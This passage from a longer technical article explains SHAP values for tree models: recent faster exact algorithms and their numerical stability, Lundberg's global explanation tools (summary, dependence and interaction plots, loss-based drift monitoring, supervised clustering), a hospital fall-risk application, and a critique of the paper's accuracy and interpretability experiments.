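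TreeSHAP can compute interaction values without a new algorithm, because the bracket is also a difference between two contributions:

$$\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

So the program runs TreeSHAP once with feature $j$ fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent, and takes half the difference in each feature's SHAP value. In Model B, Cough's SHAP value is 90 − 45 = 45 if Fever is present and 50 − 25 = 25 if Fever is absent, so half the difference is 10. Repeating this for every feature takes $O(TMLD^2)$ time, so the running time again depends on the number of features.

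### Faster algorithms, 2022 to 2025

The 2018 algorithm was fast enough for most models of ordinary size. Later work mainly helps people with very large datasets, deep trees or many interactions to compute.

In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trace progress on the path-dependent algorithm. Fast TreeSHAP, which Jilei Yang published in 2022, comes in two versions. The simpler one speeds up TreeSHAP by a constant factor. The other prepares a table for each model in advance and then needs about $D$ steps per leaf for each row instead of $D^2$. The table grows with $2^D$, which is 64 for trees of depth 6 but 65,536 for trees of depth 16. GPUTreeSHAP, also from 2022, runs the original algorithm on graphics processors by dividing the work into separate paths.

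Linear TreeSHAP (2022) reaches about $D$ steps per leaf without the table. It relies on the fact that the totals for each subset size are the coefficients of a polynomial. For the leaf worth 90 in Model B, the polynomial has one factor for each symptom:

$$\left(\tfrac12 + y\right)\left(\tfrac12 + y\right) = \tfrac14 + y + y^2$$

The polynomial's coefficients are the combined shares of the subsets with zero, one and two known features, before Shapley weighting. EXTEND multiplies the polynomial by a factor, and UNWIND divides it by a factor. Linear TreeSHAP stores the polynomial's values at a fixed set of points instead of its coefficients. Multiplying by a factor then takes one multiplication per point, and the algorithm can add up the results from many leaves before applying the Shapley weights.

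However, applying the weights requires converting the values back to coefficients, which magnifies rounding errors. The conversion inverts a Vandermonde matrix, a table of powers of the chosen points. Li, Yu and Low (2026) report in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that the factor by which the inversion can magnify errors grows exponentially with tree depth and exceeds 100,000 at depth 20. Losing five digits is usually harmless in double precision, which has about 16, but deeper trees lose more. In the worst of their tests, the error of Linear TreeSHAP was $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm.

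The 2018 algorithm also becomes unstable, but only for very deep trees. Wettenstein and colleagues trained models of increasing depth on images of clothing and checked whether the SHAP values still added up to the prediction. TreeSHAP's errors became serious beyond depth 32. This would affect few users, because XGBoost's default depth is 6.

TreeSHAP-IQ (2024) extended the polynomial method to interactions among three or more features. The computation it needs rises steeply with the number of features, because for each feature it considers every group containing that feature. With 54 features, each one belongs to 1,378 groups of three.

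The interventional algorithm has a different problem. It starts again for each background row, so explaining $n$ patients against $R$ background rows takes $n \times R$ comparisons per tree. PLTreeShap (2023) reduced the computation to an amount proportional to $n + R$. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) then presented Woodelf, a much faster algorithm that also scales with $n + R$.

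For each leaf, Woodelf turns every row into a string of bits, one for each question on the path to that leaf. A bit is 1 if the row stays on the path at that question and 0 if it leaves. In Model B, a patient with only a cough has the string 10 for the leaf worth 90. The credits from a leaf depend only on the patient's string and the background row's string, and a tree of depth 6 has at most 64 possible strings per leaf. So Woodelf counts the background rows with each string, computes the credits once for each possible patient string, and looks up each patient's credits.

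Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on a dataset of network intrusions, with about 3 million rows to explain, 4.9 million background rows and a model of 100 trees of depth 6. Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, while PLTreeShap took 44 minutes. They estimated that the standard SHAP package would take 8 years.

The last comparison overstates the gain for most users. The package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset, and if its running time is proportional to the number of background rows, 100 rows would take less than an hour and a half. Lundberg's team considered 200 background rows enough for low-variance results. Woodelf is mainly useful to people who want a background of thousands or millions of rows.

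### The Shapley value as an integral

Two papers in 2026 avoided the unstable conversion by rewriting the Shapley value as an integral. Give each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, so averaging over arrival times is the same as averaging over orders. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $p$, independently of the rest. So

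$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 B_i(p)\,dp$$

where $B_i(p)$ is the average amount that feature $i$ adds when every other feature is known with probability $p$. Wettenstein and colleagues call $p$ the participation probability. For one leaf of a tree, the average is simple to write down, because each of the other features contributes a factor of $o_j$ with probability $p$ and $z_j$ otherwise:

$$B_i^{\text{leaf}}(p) = c\,(o_i - z_i) \prod_{j \neq i} \bigl[(1-p)\,z_j + p\,o_j\bigr]$$

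For Cough and the leaf worth 90 in Model B, this is 90 × ½ × (½(1 − p) + p) = 22.5(1 + p). Its integral from 0 to 1 is 33.75, as before.

The integral is easy to compute because $B_i$ is a polynomial. If a path uses $d$ different features, the product has $d - 1$ factors, so the degree is at most $d - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the integral from the polynomial's values at a few well-chosen points, and with $n$ points it is exact up to degree $2n - 1$. One point is enough for Model B, where the integral of $22.5(1 + p)$ equals its value at $p = \tfrac12$, which is 33.75. Every factor in the product lies between 0 and 1, which avoids the large cancellations that caused errors in the older algorithms.

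Li and colleagues published the first of these algorithms, TreeGrad-Shap. It uses about $D/2$ points, which is always enough for an exact answer, and takes about as much computation as Linear TreeSHAP. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues released in May 2026, always uses eight points.

Eight points give an exact answer for degrees up to 15, and so for any path with up to 16 different features. On paths with more features the answer is approximate, but the error is smaller than the rounding error in the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost returns, which is about 6 in 100 million. The hardest test used a model with trees up to 52 questions deep and up to 48 different features on a path. An exact answer there would take 24 points, but six gave acceptable accuracy, and using more than eight brought no practical improvement.

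This evidence for long paths comes from experiments, not a proof. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, prove an error bound that shrinks geometrically as the number of points grows. Their program uses the bound to choose the number of points in advance, given the largest error the user will accept. The bound does not cover rounding errors.

A fixed number of points also suits modern processors, which work fastest when they apply the same operation to several numbers at once. Wettenstein and colleagues compared their algorithm with the existing ones on 12 XGBoost models, three sizes for each of four datasets. For groups of three features, they compared Python versions on fewer models. A speedup below 1 means the new algorithm was slower.

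| Task | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, ordinary processor | TreeSHAP | 1.06 to 10.59 |
| SHAP values, graphics processor | GPUTreeSHAP | 1.84 to 6.95 |
| Pairwise interactions, ordinary processor | TreeSHAP | 3.80 to 58.11 |
| Pairwise interactions, graphics processor | GPUTreeSHAP | 0.43 to 6.65 |
| Interactions of three features | TreeSHAP-IQ | 18.73 to 26.49 |

The median speedup on an ordinary processor was 3.84 for SHAP values and 12.86 for pairwise interactions. The new algorithm was slower than GPUTreeSHAP on three of the 11 models with pairwise results. It was about 1,200 times faster than TreeSHAP-IQ for groups of six features, on a single model.

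The time saved depends on the size of the model. For the largest model of clothing images, which had 10,000 trees up to 16 questions deep, explaining 1,000 predictions took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. For a small model of California house prices, both algorithms took about 0.003 seconds.

XGBoost's developers had merged the CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP by May 2026, for the release after 3.2.0, while the GPU version was still in progress. Existing programs need no changes. The SHAP package also benefits, because it passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost. Quadrature-TreeSHAP does not replace the interventional algorithm.

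### What stays hard

Computing exact Shapley values for models in general is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Nadel and Wettenstein note that for neural networks it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems that researchers believe to be harder still. The tree method does not carry over to neural networks because each unit in a plain network mixes all the input features, and the output does not break up into rules that use a few features each.

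Mohammadi and colleagues apply the same integral to any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature, which includes some regression and survival models. On a survival problem with 396,065 features, explaining one prediction exactly took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one in a million cut this to 0.36 seconds.

Trees have difficult cases too. The work in Woodelf's preparation step grows with $3^D$ for trees of depth $D$, which is 729 at depth 6 but about 43 million at depth 16. Nadel and Wettenstein expect older algorithms to be faster on very deep trees or small datasets. High-order interactions take a lot of computation with any algorithm because there are so many of them. A table with 54 features has about 25.8 million groups of six. A group gets credit only if its features appear together on some path, but a large model with deep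 trees has very many such paths.

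## 2020: from many local explanations to a view of the whole model

Once an exact explanation takes a fraction of a second, an analyst can explain every row of a dataset instead of a few interesting ones. The result is a table of SHAP values with one row per patient and one column per feature. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg's team presented five tools that use such a table to show how the whole model behaves. They tried the tools on boosted trees for three medical datasets.

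| Dataset | Rows | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 14,407 people | 79 | Risk of death over 20 years of follow-up |
| Chronic kidney disease | 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients | 333 | Whether the patient will reach end-stage kidney disease within four years |
| Hospital procedures | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | How long an upcoming procedure will take |

The mortality data come from NHANES I, a US health survey that began in the early 1970s. The kidney data come from the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort, a study that follows people with kidney disease, and the hospital data come from electronic medical records. (The paper describes the hospital outcome in one place as the length of the patient's stay, but its examples concern the length of procedures.) Anyone can download the mortality data, but researchers have to request the kidney data from the US institute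 that holds them. Privacy restrictions keep the hospital data closed, so outsiders cannot rerun the monitoring experiments described below.

SHAP values have the same units as the model's output, which is a log hazard for the mortality model and the log-odds of end-stage disease for the kidney model. The hazard is the rate at which people die among those still alive, and adding 0.6 to its logarithm multiplies it by about 1.8.

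### Why start from single predictions

A common way to describe a complicated model is to fit a simple model to its predictions and interpret the simple one. For Model B, the risk score based on cough and fever, the best-fitting linear equation starts at 25, adds 25 if the patient has a cough and subtracts 25 if not, then adds 20 for a fever and subtracts 20 for no fever. It predicts 70 for a patient with both symptoms, whose Model B score is 90, and −20 for a patient with neither, whose Model B score is 0.

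The SHAP values for the same four kinds of patient make no such errors:

| Patient | Cough | Fever | Total, with the average of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| Fever only | −35 | 10 | 0 |
| Cough only | 15 | −30 | 10 |
| Both | 35 | 30 | 90 |

Lundberg and colleagues argue that a local explanation can be simple and still match the model's prediction exactly, because it covers only one patient. A global summary that is simple enough to read usually gets some patients wrong. Plotting all the local explanations together gives a global picture that matches the model for every patient in the dataset.

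Credits can add up to each prediction and still be wrong for individual features. Saabas credits add up, but they rank Fever above Cough in Model B for a patient with both. The argument needs the individual credits to be right, so the team tested them with a benchmark of 15 measures. They compared ten explanation methods on three kinds of tree model, and TreeSHAP had the best overall results on the kidney data and on two synthetic datasets.

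The benchmark is not fully independent of the methods it compares. Many of its measures hide features from the model, either by replacing them with their average or by filling in randomly sampled values. SHAP defines a feature's contribution by what happens when the feature is hidden, so it was likely to do well. The team acknowledged that a rival method, MAPLE, which scored poorly, was at a disadvantage because it measures how the output responds to small changes.

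### Summary plots

The simplest tool averages the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over the dataset. With $\phi_j^{(i)}$ as the SHAP value of feature $j$ for person $i$, and $n$ people, the mean absolute SHAP is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

The score inherits the consistency of SHAP values, but it combines the size of an effect with how common it is. Suppose one person in 100 has an abnormal blood result that adds 2 to their log hazard, which multiplies their hazard by more than seven. The mean absolute SHAP value for that result is about 0.04. A trait that half of all people have, and that adds 0.08 to the log hazard, gets the same score even though it raises the hazard by only 8%.

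A SHAP summary plot shows the averages in a bar chart, with a second panel beside it. In that panel, each feature has a row with one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is the person's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows whether their value for the feature is high or low. Dots that land in the same place pile up, so a common effect forms a thick cluster and a rare one a thin tail.

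High blood protein is the main example in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Its bar in the importance chart is short because it hardly affects the prediction for most people, so an analyst who looked only at the bars would probably ignore it. But in the dot plot, a long tail stretches to the right, made up of people whose high blood protein greatly raises their predicted risk of death. The dot plot also shows the direction of effects, which the bar chart cannot. For instance, men's log hazard is about 0.6 higher than women's.

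In the mortality model, the long tails always point towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to die abnormally early when a medical measurement is out of range, but few ways to live abnormally long. That is plausible, but the tails consist of a few people with extreme measurements, so the model had little data to learn from in that range.

Mean absolute SHAP has become a common measure of importance across the sciences. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) collects examples, including a study that used the score to choose 20 of 48 features and another that called a feature significant if its score was at least twice the average. Rules like these could easily discard a feature like blood protein.

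### Choosing features

Analysts often train a tree model to find out which features matter, then drop the rest. To compare importance scores for this task, the team simulated 1,000 datasets with 200 features each. They fitted either one tree or ten trees, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP, by Gain and by permutation importance. Mean absolute SHAP was better than the other two at identifying the features that affected the outcome (P < 10⁻⁷).

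One likely reason is that Gain underestimates the importance of features near the root of a tree. Adding trees with different structures reduces that bias, so the advantage may be smaller for a model with thousands of trees than for one with ten.

Later simulations were less favourable. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) compared importance scores for boosted trees on six simulated datasets, and both SHAP and XGBoost's gain consistently did badly. Many features in these datasets were very highly correlated. When two features are nearly identical, a boosted model may split on both, and SHAP then assigns importance to both, even if only one affects the outcome. According to the paper, this is to be expected, since SHAP is meant to attribute a model's output to the features it uses, not to select among them.

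The type of model may matter more than the importance score. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) simulated outcomes with ten features and compared how well different models recovered the true features. It used SAGE, a global method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among the features. When the outcome depended only on interactions, the boosted-tree libraries CatBoost and LightGBM had F1 scores of about 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 means finding all the true features and no others. An elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty similar to the lasso's, scored 0.36. Pretrained neural networks did about as well as the boosted trees.

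### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature in detail. Each dot is a person, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In Model B, patients with a cough have a SHAP value for Cough of either 15 or 35, depending on whether they also have a fever. If the effects of the two symptoms added up, these patients' dots would all be in the same place. Vertical spread among people with the same feature value is a sign that the feature interacts with others.

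In the mortality model, for example, the SHAP value for a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 180 mmHg ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6. So the same reading multiplies the predicted hazard by about 1.2 for some people and by 1.8 for others. Colouring the dots by age shows that high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more for people who have it early in life.

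The curves also agree with earlier medical research on where risk starts to rise. In the kidney model, predicted risk increases from about 125 mmHg, and the mortality model has a similar turning point. The dots are again spread out vertically, partly because of differences in blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

A dependence plot that agrees with clinical knowledge is reassuring, but it describes the model rather than the patients. Trees can learn interactions from noise, and these produce vertical spread just as real ones do. The plot does show how many people have each blood pressure, so a reader can tell when a curve depends on only a few of them.

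### Interaction plots

Several features can contribute to the spread in a dependence plot, and interaction plots use SHAP interaction values to separate their effects. In Model B, the interaction with Fever accounts for +10 of Cough's SHAP value if the patient has both symptoms and −10 if the patient has only a cough. Subtracting it moves the dots at 35 and 15 to the same height, 25. The team likewise split the dependence plot for blood pressure in the mortality model into one plot without the age interaction and one with only the age interaction. The heights in the two plots add up to the original.

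They also plotted the interaction between sex and age. Being male always increases the predicted risk of death, so the summary plot has men on one side and women on the other. In the interaction plot, the difference in predicted risk between men and women changes with age and is widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that men's higher rate of death from cardiovascular disease around that age could explain this.

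In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk more if blood urea nitrogen is also high. White cell counts rise with inflammation, so this fits the idea that inflammation speeds up the decline of kidneys that are already working poorly. This is only a lead, because the model learned from observational data, and the plot could look the same if, for example, a third condition raised both measurements in the sickest patients.

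### Monitoring a model after deployment

A model can become less accurate after a hospital starts using it, because equipment, staff or record-keeping change. Developers usually track the average error, and sometimes statistics on the input columns. Lundberg and colleagues instead used the variant of TreeSHAP that explains the loss to divide each prediction's error among the features, then plotted each feature's share over time. A share is negative if the feature reduced the error and positive if it increased it.

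They tested this on past data, training the hospital model on the first year of procedures and treating the next three years as if the model were in use. They gave three examples:

- **Swapped rooms.** The team deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through, to imitate a common data-processing bug. The average error gave no sign of it. The plot for the feature "in room 6" changed sharply at the point of the swap.
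- **A broken field.** The error credited to general anesthesia spiked soon after the first year. The team traced the spike to a group of procedures where the anesthesia field was blank, because of a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. Nobody had noticed it before.
- **Drift.** Knowing whether a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, made predictions more accurate at first. The benefit gradually disappeared, and eventually the feature made predictions worse (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the trend). The cause was a change in how long atrial fibrillation procedures took, after changes in technology and staffing.

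The average error can hide such problems. If the two rooms handled 2% of procedures, and the swap raised the error for those procedures by 10%, the overall error would rise by only 0.2%, which could be less than the normal variation from week to week.

The blank field and the drift are better evidence than the swapped rooms, since the team created the swap and knew which plot to check. A hospital would have to watch all 2,185 features, and with a 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 109 of them would trigger an alarm by chance. The atrial fibrillation trend would remain significant after any reasonable correction for this, but a smaller problem might not. Tens of thousands of procedures also make a tiny p-value easier to reach, so the p-value doesn't measure how much the drift harmed the predictions.

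Explaining the loss also requires the true outcomes. These are known within hours for a procedure, but a model that predicts deaths over 20 years would be obsolete before anyone could monitor it this way. Commercial tools avoid the problem by explaining the predictions instead. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI track feature attributions and treat changes as a possible sign of worse performance. According to the paper, nobody knows when this reliably detects a real drop in performance.

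The substitute can also fail in the other direction, when explanations stay stable while predictions get worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained a random forest on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and then altered the age and race columns of the test data. Among people whose true outcome was negative, the share wrongly classified as positive rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Overall accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. The averaged SHAP values stayed largely stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after the change. Explaining the loss might have revealed the problem, but only once the outcomes were known.

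### Grouping patients by their explanations

The last tool looks for groups of similar patients, or for the main ways in which patients differ. Ordinary clustering depends heavily on units. Take the four hospital patients from the start:

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | SHAP for age | SHAP for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 120 | −3 | −1 |
| B | 50 | 160 | −3 | +1 |
| C | 70 | 125 | +3 | −1 |
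| D | 75 | 165 | +3 | +1 |

On the raw numbers, the distance from A to C is about 25 and from A to B about 40. Clustering would therefore group A with C, who stayed in hospital four times as long. If the hospital recorded blood pressure in centimetres of mercury instead of millimetres, A would be closer to B. Rescaling every column to the same spread removes the dependence on units but gives an irrelevant column as much weight as an important one.

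SHAP values solve both problems, because they all have the units of the model's output and are always zero for a feature the model ignores. In the table, A is 2 days from B and 6 days from C, so A and B form one group and C and D the other. Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering, because the predicted outcome determines which differences count.

In the mortality data, the method grouped people who had similar risks for similar reasons. The groups included people with high blood pressure at an early age, underweight women aged 25 to 35, and men aged 40 to 50 with liver or bone problems. In the kidney data, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most, to reduce the 333 SHAP values for each visit to two numbers. The two directions separated patients at risk because of urine measurements, such as the ratio of protein to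 creatinine, from those at risk because of blood measurements, such as creatinine. The same analysis of the raw columns was far harder to interpret.

The kidney result mostly confirms what specialists knew, since they already recommend measuring blood and urine in parallel, so it is a useful check of the method rather than a medical discovery.

Clinical researchers took up the idea. *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* reports that Cooper and colleagues used it to sort patients by their COVID-19 symptoms, and that Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues used it to find groups of blood cancer patients with very different responses to COVID-19 vaccines. That paper credits Cooper and colleagues with introducing the approach, although the 2019 preprint on TreeSHAP already contained it.

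### Fall risk in a German hospital

A much larger application concerns falls among hospital patients. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records for inpatient prevention planning*, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) used the records of 932,102 patients at a German university hospital, of whom about 1% fell during a stay. Their model was a weighted combination of several models, not boosted trees alone. They clustered the SHAP values of 3,016 patients who fell and whom the model had flagged, which gave nine risk profiles. They then assigned 9,139 flagged patients from held-out data to the nearest profile.

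The share of patients who fell ranged from 12.5% in one profile to 45.0% in another. Clustering the same patients on the raw columns gave ranges only 7 to 11 percentage points wide.

Most of this advantage comes from two small profiles. In one, 45.0% of 140 patients fell, and in the other, 24.8% of 113 patients fell. The remaining seven profiles contain 97% of the patients, and their fall rates range only from 12.5% to 18.8%, no wider than the ranges from the raw columns. The model had also given the 140 patients an average predicted risk of 36.6%, so sorting by predicted risk alone would have put many of them at the top.

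The profiles are more useful for telling apart patients with similar risk. Two of them had fall rates of 13.8% and 13.6%, but early rehabilitation and physical therapy contributed most to the predictions in one, and complex treatment, including radiotherapy and chemotherapy, contributed most in the other. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues suggest that nurses could check the mobility of patients in the rehabilitation profile and look for fatigue or nerve damage in patients in the treatment profile.

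There are two reasons for caution about using the profiles on a ward. First, the main model used each patient's record up to their first fall, or up to discharge if they did not fall. A version that used only the first 24 hours after admission was much less accurate, with an 80% chance of ranking a patient who fell above one who did not, compared with 95% for the main model. Second, the study matched profiles to preventive measures using published guidelines, but did not test whether patients fell less often as a result.

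## 2020: the experiments behind the claim about accuracy and interpretability

Lundberg's team based the claim on two experiments, both shown in one figure of *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. The first compares the accuracy of three kinds of model on the medical datasets. In the second, the team uses simulated outcomes to argue that a boosted model can be easier to interpret than a linear one.

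### Accuracy on three datasets

On each dataset, the team trained boosted trees with XGBoost, a linear model with a penalty on its coefficients, and a neural network. The outcomes differ, so each dataset has its own measure of accuracy:

- For mortality, the C-statistic. Given two people, this is the chance that the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died first. Guessing scores 0.5.
- For kidney disease, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged visits that end-stage disease really followed, and recall is the share of all such visits that the model flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the model flags more and more visits.
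- For hospital procedures, R², the share of the variation in duration that the predictions account for.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Linear model | Neural network | P-value, trees against linear | P-value, trees against network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.816 | < 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Kidney disease | 0.890 | 0.871 | 0.872 | < 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hospital procedures | 0.674 | 0.595 | 0.629 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |

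Boosted trees performed best on all three datasets. The team calculated p-values by retraining the models on 100 random splits of the data into training and test rows. On the kidney dataset, the difference between boosted trees and the neural network was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). That p-value is in the methods section of *Explainable AI for Trees*, and the journal figure has no star for the comparison.

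The trees' advantage was much clearer on the hospital data than on the mortality data. For mortality, the trees ordered about five more pairs of people correctly per 1,000 than the network did, and eight more than the linear model. On the hospital data, the trees left 32.6% of the variation unexplained, compared with 37.1% for the network and 40.5% for the linear model, so the network's squared error was about 14% higher than the trees'.

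The p-values show that the ranking holds when the same rows are reshuffled, but not that it would hold in another hospital or on another table. For the kidney data, the methods describe a random split of the visits and do not mention keeping each patient's visits together. Patients average 2.7 visits, so many probably had visits in both the training and the test rows. A flexible model could then identify a patient from fixed attributes and repeat the outcome it had already learned. This would inflate the accuracy of the trees and the network more than that of the linear model.

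The hospital comparison also mixes years. Its training and test procedures come from the same four-year period, whereas a hospital would train on past procedures and predict outcomes for future ones. The team split the data by date for its monitoring examples but did not compare the three kinds of model on that split.

### How good the neural networks were

The mortality network had a single hidden layer of 20 units, or about 1,600 weights for 79 features. Training it to convergence took hours on a GPU server, so the team tuned it by hand, one setting at a time. The team also tuned the boosted model one setting at a time, but each attempt was presumably much quicker, which allows a more thorough search.

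The team put more work into the other two networks. For kidney disease, it tried ordinary layered networks and convolutional ones, which apply the same learned transformation to many features. The best on the validation data was a small convolutional network, with 15 filters followed by a layer of 10 units. Because results vary slightly between training runs, the team trained it 10 times and kept the best run. For the hospital data, the team searched networks of up to three layers and up to 4,096 units per layer. The best network had a single layer of 1,024 units and a dropout rate of 0.75, so training switched off a random three quarters of the units at each step.

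That is a fair effort for a comparison that takes up one panel of one figure. The hospital network in particular got a fair test, and larger networks did no better, which suggests that size was not the problem. The mortality network is a weak baseline, though, and it still trailed by only 0.005.

The models also received different inputs. The trees got the original data with its missing values, while the linear model and the neural network got data in which each missing value was replaced by the column's average. In medical records a missing value can be informative, since doctors order a test for a reason. XGBoost can learn which branch suits rows with a missing value, but once the gaps are filled with averages, a patient who never had the test looks the same as one with an average result. Extra columns recording which values were missing would have given the linear model and the network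 the same information. Part of the trees' advantage may come from how the team prepared the data.

The experiment easily supports the claim that tree-based models "can be more accurate". The journal version goes further, stating that they "consistently outperform standard deep models" on tabular data. Three medical datasets are not enough to support this stronger claim, which rests mainly on a citation of the 2016 XGBoost paper. The preprint also cites results from data science competitions. The later *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* again found boosted trees ahead of linear models and neural networks on almost all of its tasks, but it came from the same developers. Independent benchmarks on dozens of tabular datasets began to appear in 2021.

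### A simulation with a known answer

To compare interpretability, the team needed to know which features affected the outcome, and nobody knows that for actual deaths. The team therefore kept the 79 features from the real mortality data but simulated the outcome, making a person's risk depend only on age and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height).

The team picked these two features from SHAP dependence plots of models trained on the real deaths. Risk rose steadily with age and followed a U-shape for BMI, with very thin and very heavy people at higher risk. With $a$ and $b$ as age and BMI in standard deviations from their averages, the simulated risk is

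$$y = \sigma\bigl(1.265\,a + 0.023 + (1-p)(0.388\,b - 0.325) + p\,(0.171\,b^2 - 1)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, and $p$ sets the shape of BMI's effect. At $p = 0$ the effect is a straight line, at $p = 1$ it is a U with its lowest point at the average BMI, and in between it is a mixture of the two. The team made 11 datasets, with $p$ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Age always contributes between −2 and 2 to the log-odds, and BMI between −1 and 1, so age stays the more important feature.

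(The preprint prints the coefficient of $b^2$ as 1.714, but this must be a misprint if the description is right. It would give the heaviest people a contribution of about 19 instead of 1, while 0.171 gives exactly the stated range.)

The team trained boosted trees and a logistic regression on all 79 features of each dataset. It tuned the trees' depth between 1 and 10 and the regression's lasso penalty over nine powers of ten. Then it computed SHAP values for every person and measured what share of their total absolute value went to the 77 features that had no effect on the outcome.

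The trees used only age and BMI at every level of nonlinearity. The linear model gave more credit to irrelevant features as nonlinearity increased. The plot's scale stops at 20%, so even at the worst level most of the credit went to relevant features. Changing the strength of the lasso penalty did not solve the problem.

The linear model predicted better than the trees when the relationship was only slightly curved. A straight line is then close to the truth, while trees have to approximate a slope with steps. Once the curvature passed a certain point, the trees predicted better.

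### Why a linear model credits the wrong features

A linear model's SHAP values have a simple formula, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives for independent features. Suppose the model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a coefficient $\beta_j$ and adds a constant $\beta_0$. If we know only the features in the set $S$ and fill in the rest with their averages, the model's expected output is

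$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$$

Learning feature $i$ replaces $\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The change is the same whichever features we already know, so there is nothing to average over the orderings:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr)$$

This no longer holds if the features are dependent and we fill in the unknown ones accordingly, because learning someone's BMI also changes what we expect their blood pressure to be. In the simulation, Lundberg's team filled in unknown features as if they were independent, so a feature gets credit from the linear model only if its coefficient is not zero. The question is then why the fitting procedure gives irrelevant features nonzero coefficients.

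In an invented example, there are eight people, two each with a BMI of 20, 25, 30 and 35. The outcome is 8 for the two with a BMI of 35 and 0 for everyone else. Only one person has diabetes, and that person has a BMI of 35. Diabetes has no effect on the outcome.

A line fitted to BMI alone cannot match the jump, so it predicts too much for people with a BMI of 30 and too little for those at 35. The one person with diabetes happens to be among those for whom the line is too low, so adding diabetes to the equation reduces the sum of squared errors from 38.4 to 29.5. The fitted coefficients are 0.37 per point of BMI and 3.7 for diabetes. For the person with diabetes, the formula above credits 2.8 to BMI and 3.2 to diabetes, although diabetes has no effect on the outcome. Over all eight people, diabetes gets 30% of the credit. A decision tree can fit the jump with a single split at a BMI of 32.5,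 and it gives diabetes no credit.

The same thing happens in the simulation on a larger scale. Many of the 77 irrelevant columns are related to age and BMI, often along a curve, so the linear model can combine them to approximate a curved effect. For example, one column might rise steadily with BMI while another rises and then levels off. With a positive coefficient on the first and a negative one on the second, their contributions mostly cancel and leave a curve, so neither coefficient can be read as the effect of its column. The team found that the linear model with all 79 features predicted slightly better than one restricted to age and BMI, so combining the columns this way does improve accuracy. This also explains why the lasso penalty failed to remove them.

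### How much the simulation proves

Adding a column for BMI squared would have fixed the linear model. The simulated log-odds are a sum of age, BMI and BMI squared, so a logistic regression with that column has exactly the right form at every level of nonlinearity in the simulation. It would not need other features to approximate the curve. Statisticians routinely check for such curves and add terms for them, but the trees beat a linear model that had not been checked this way. That is a realistic comparison, since many people do fit linear models without checking, but it isn't the best one. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, would not need the extra column.

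The outcomes also had no noise. The models learned from each person's exact probability of death, whereas a real dataset would record only whether the person died. The team left out the noise to avoid averaging over many random repetitions. But someone with a 30% risk either dies or doesn't, so the recorded outcome is off by 0.3 or 0.7. With 77 irrelevant columns, some will match these errors by chance, and boosted trees are flexible enough to pick up such matches. With realistic outcomes, they would probably give irrelevant features some credit, but we can't tell how much from this simulation.

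A tree can also split on a proxy instead of the true feature. It will do so if a column separates the high-risk people better than BMI does in a single split, as a column for "unusually thin or heavy" would. The real table seems to have no such column for BMI. The simulation covers one table and one formula, with two true features that do not interact. The team chose the U-shape based on explanations of models it was about to defend, though a U-shaped link between BMI and mortality is plausible anyway.

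The result is still useful because it explains how the error arises as well as giving an example. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship in a table with many correlated columns is likely to give some columns credit that belongs to others. How often this matters depends on how curved the relationships are and whether the analyst looks for curves.

### Does this make trees more interpretable?

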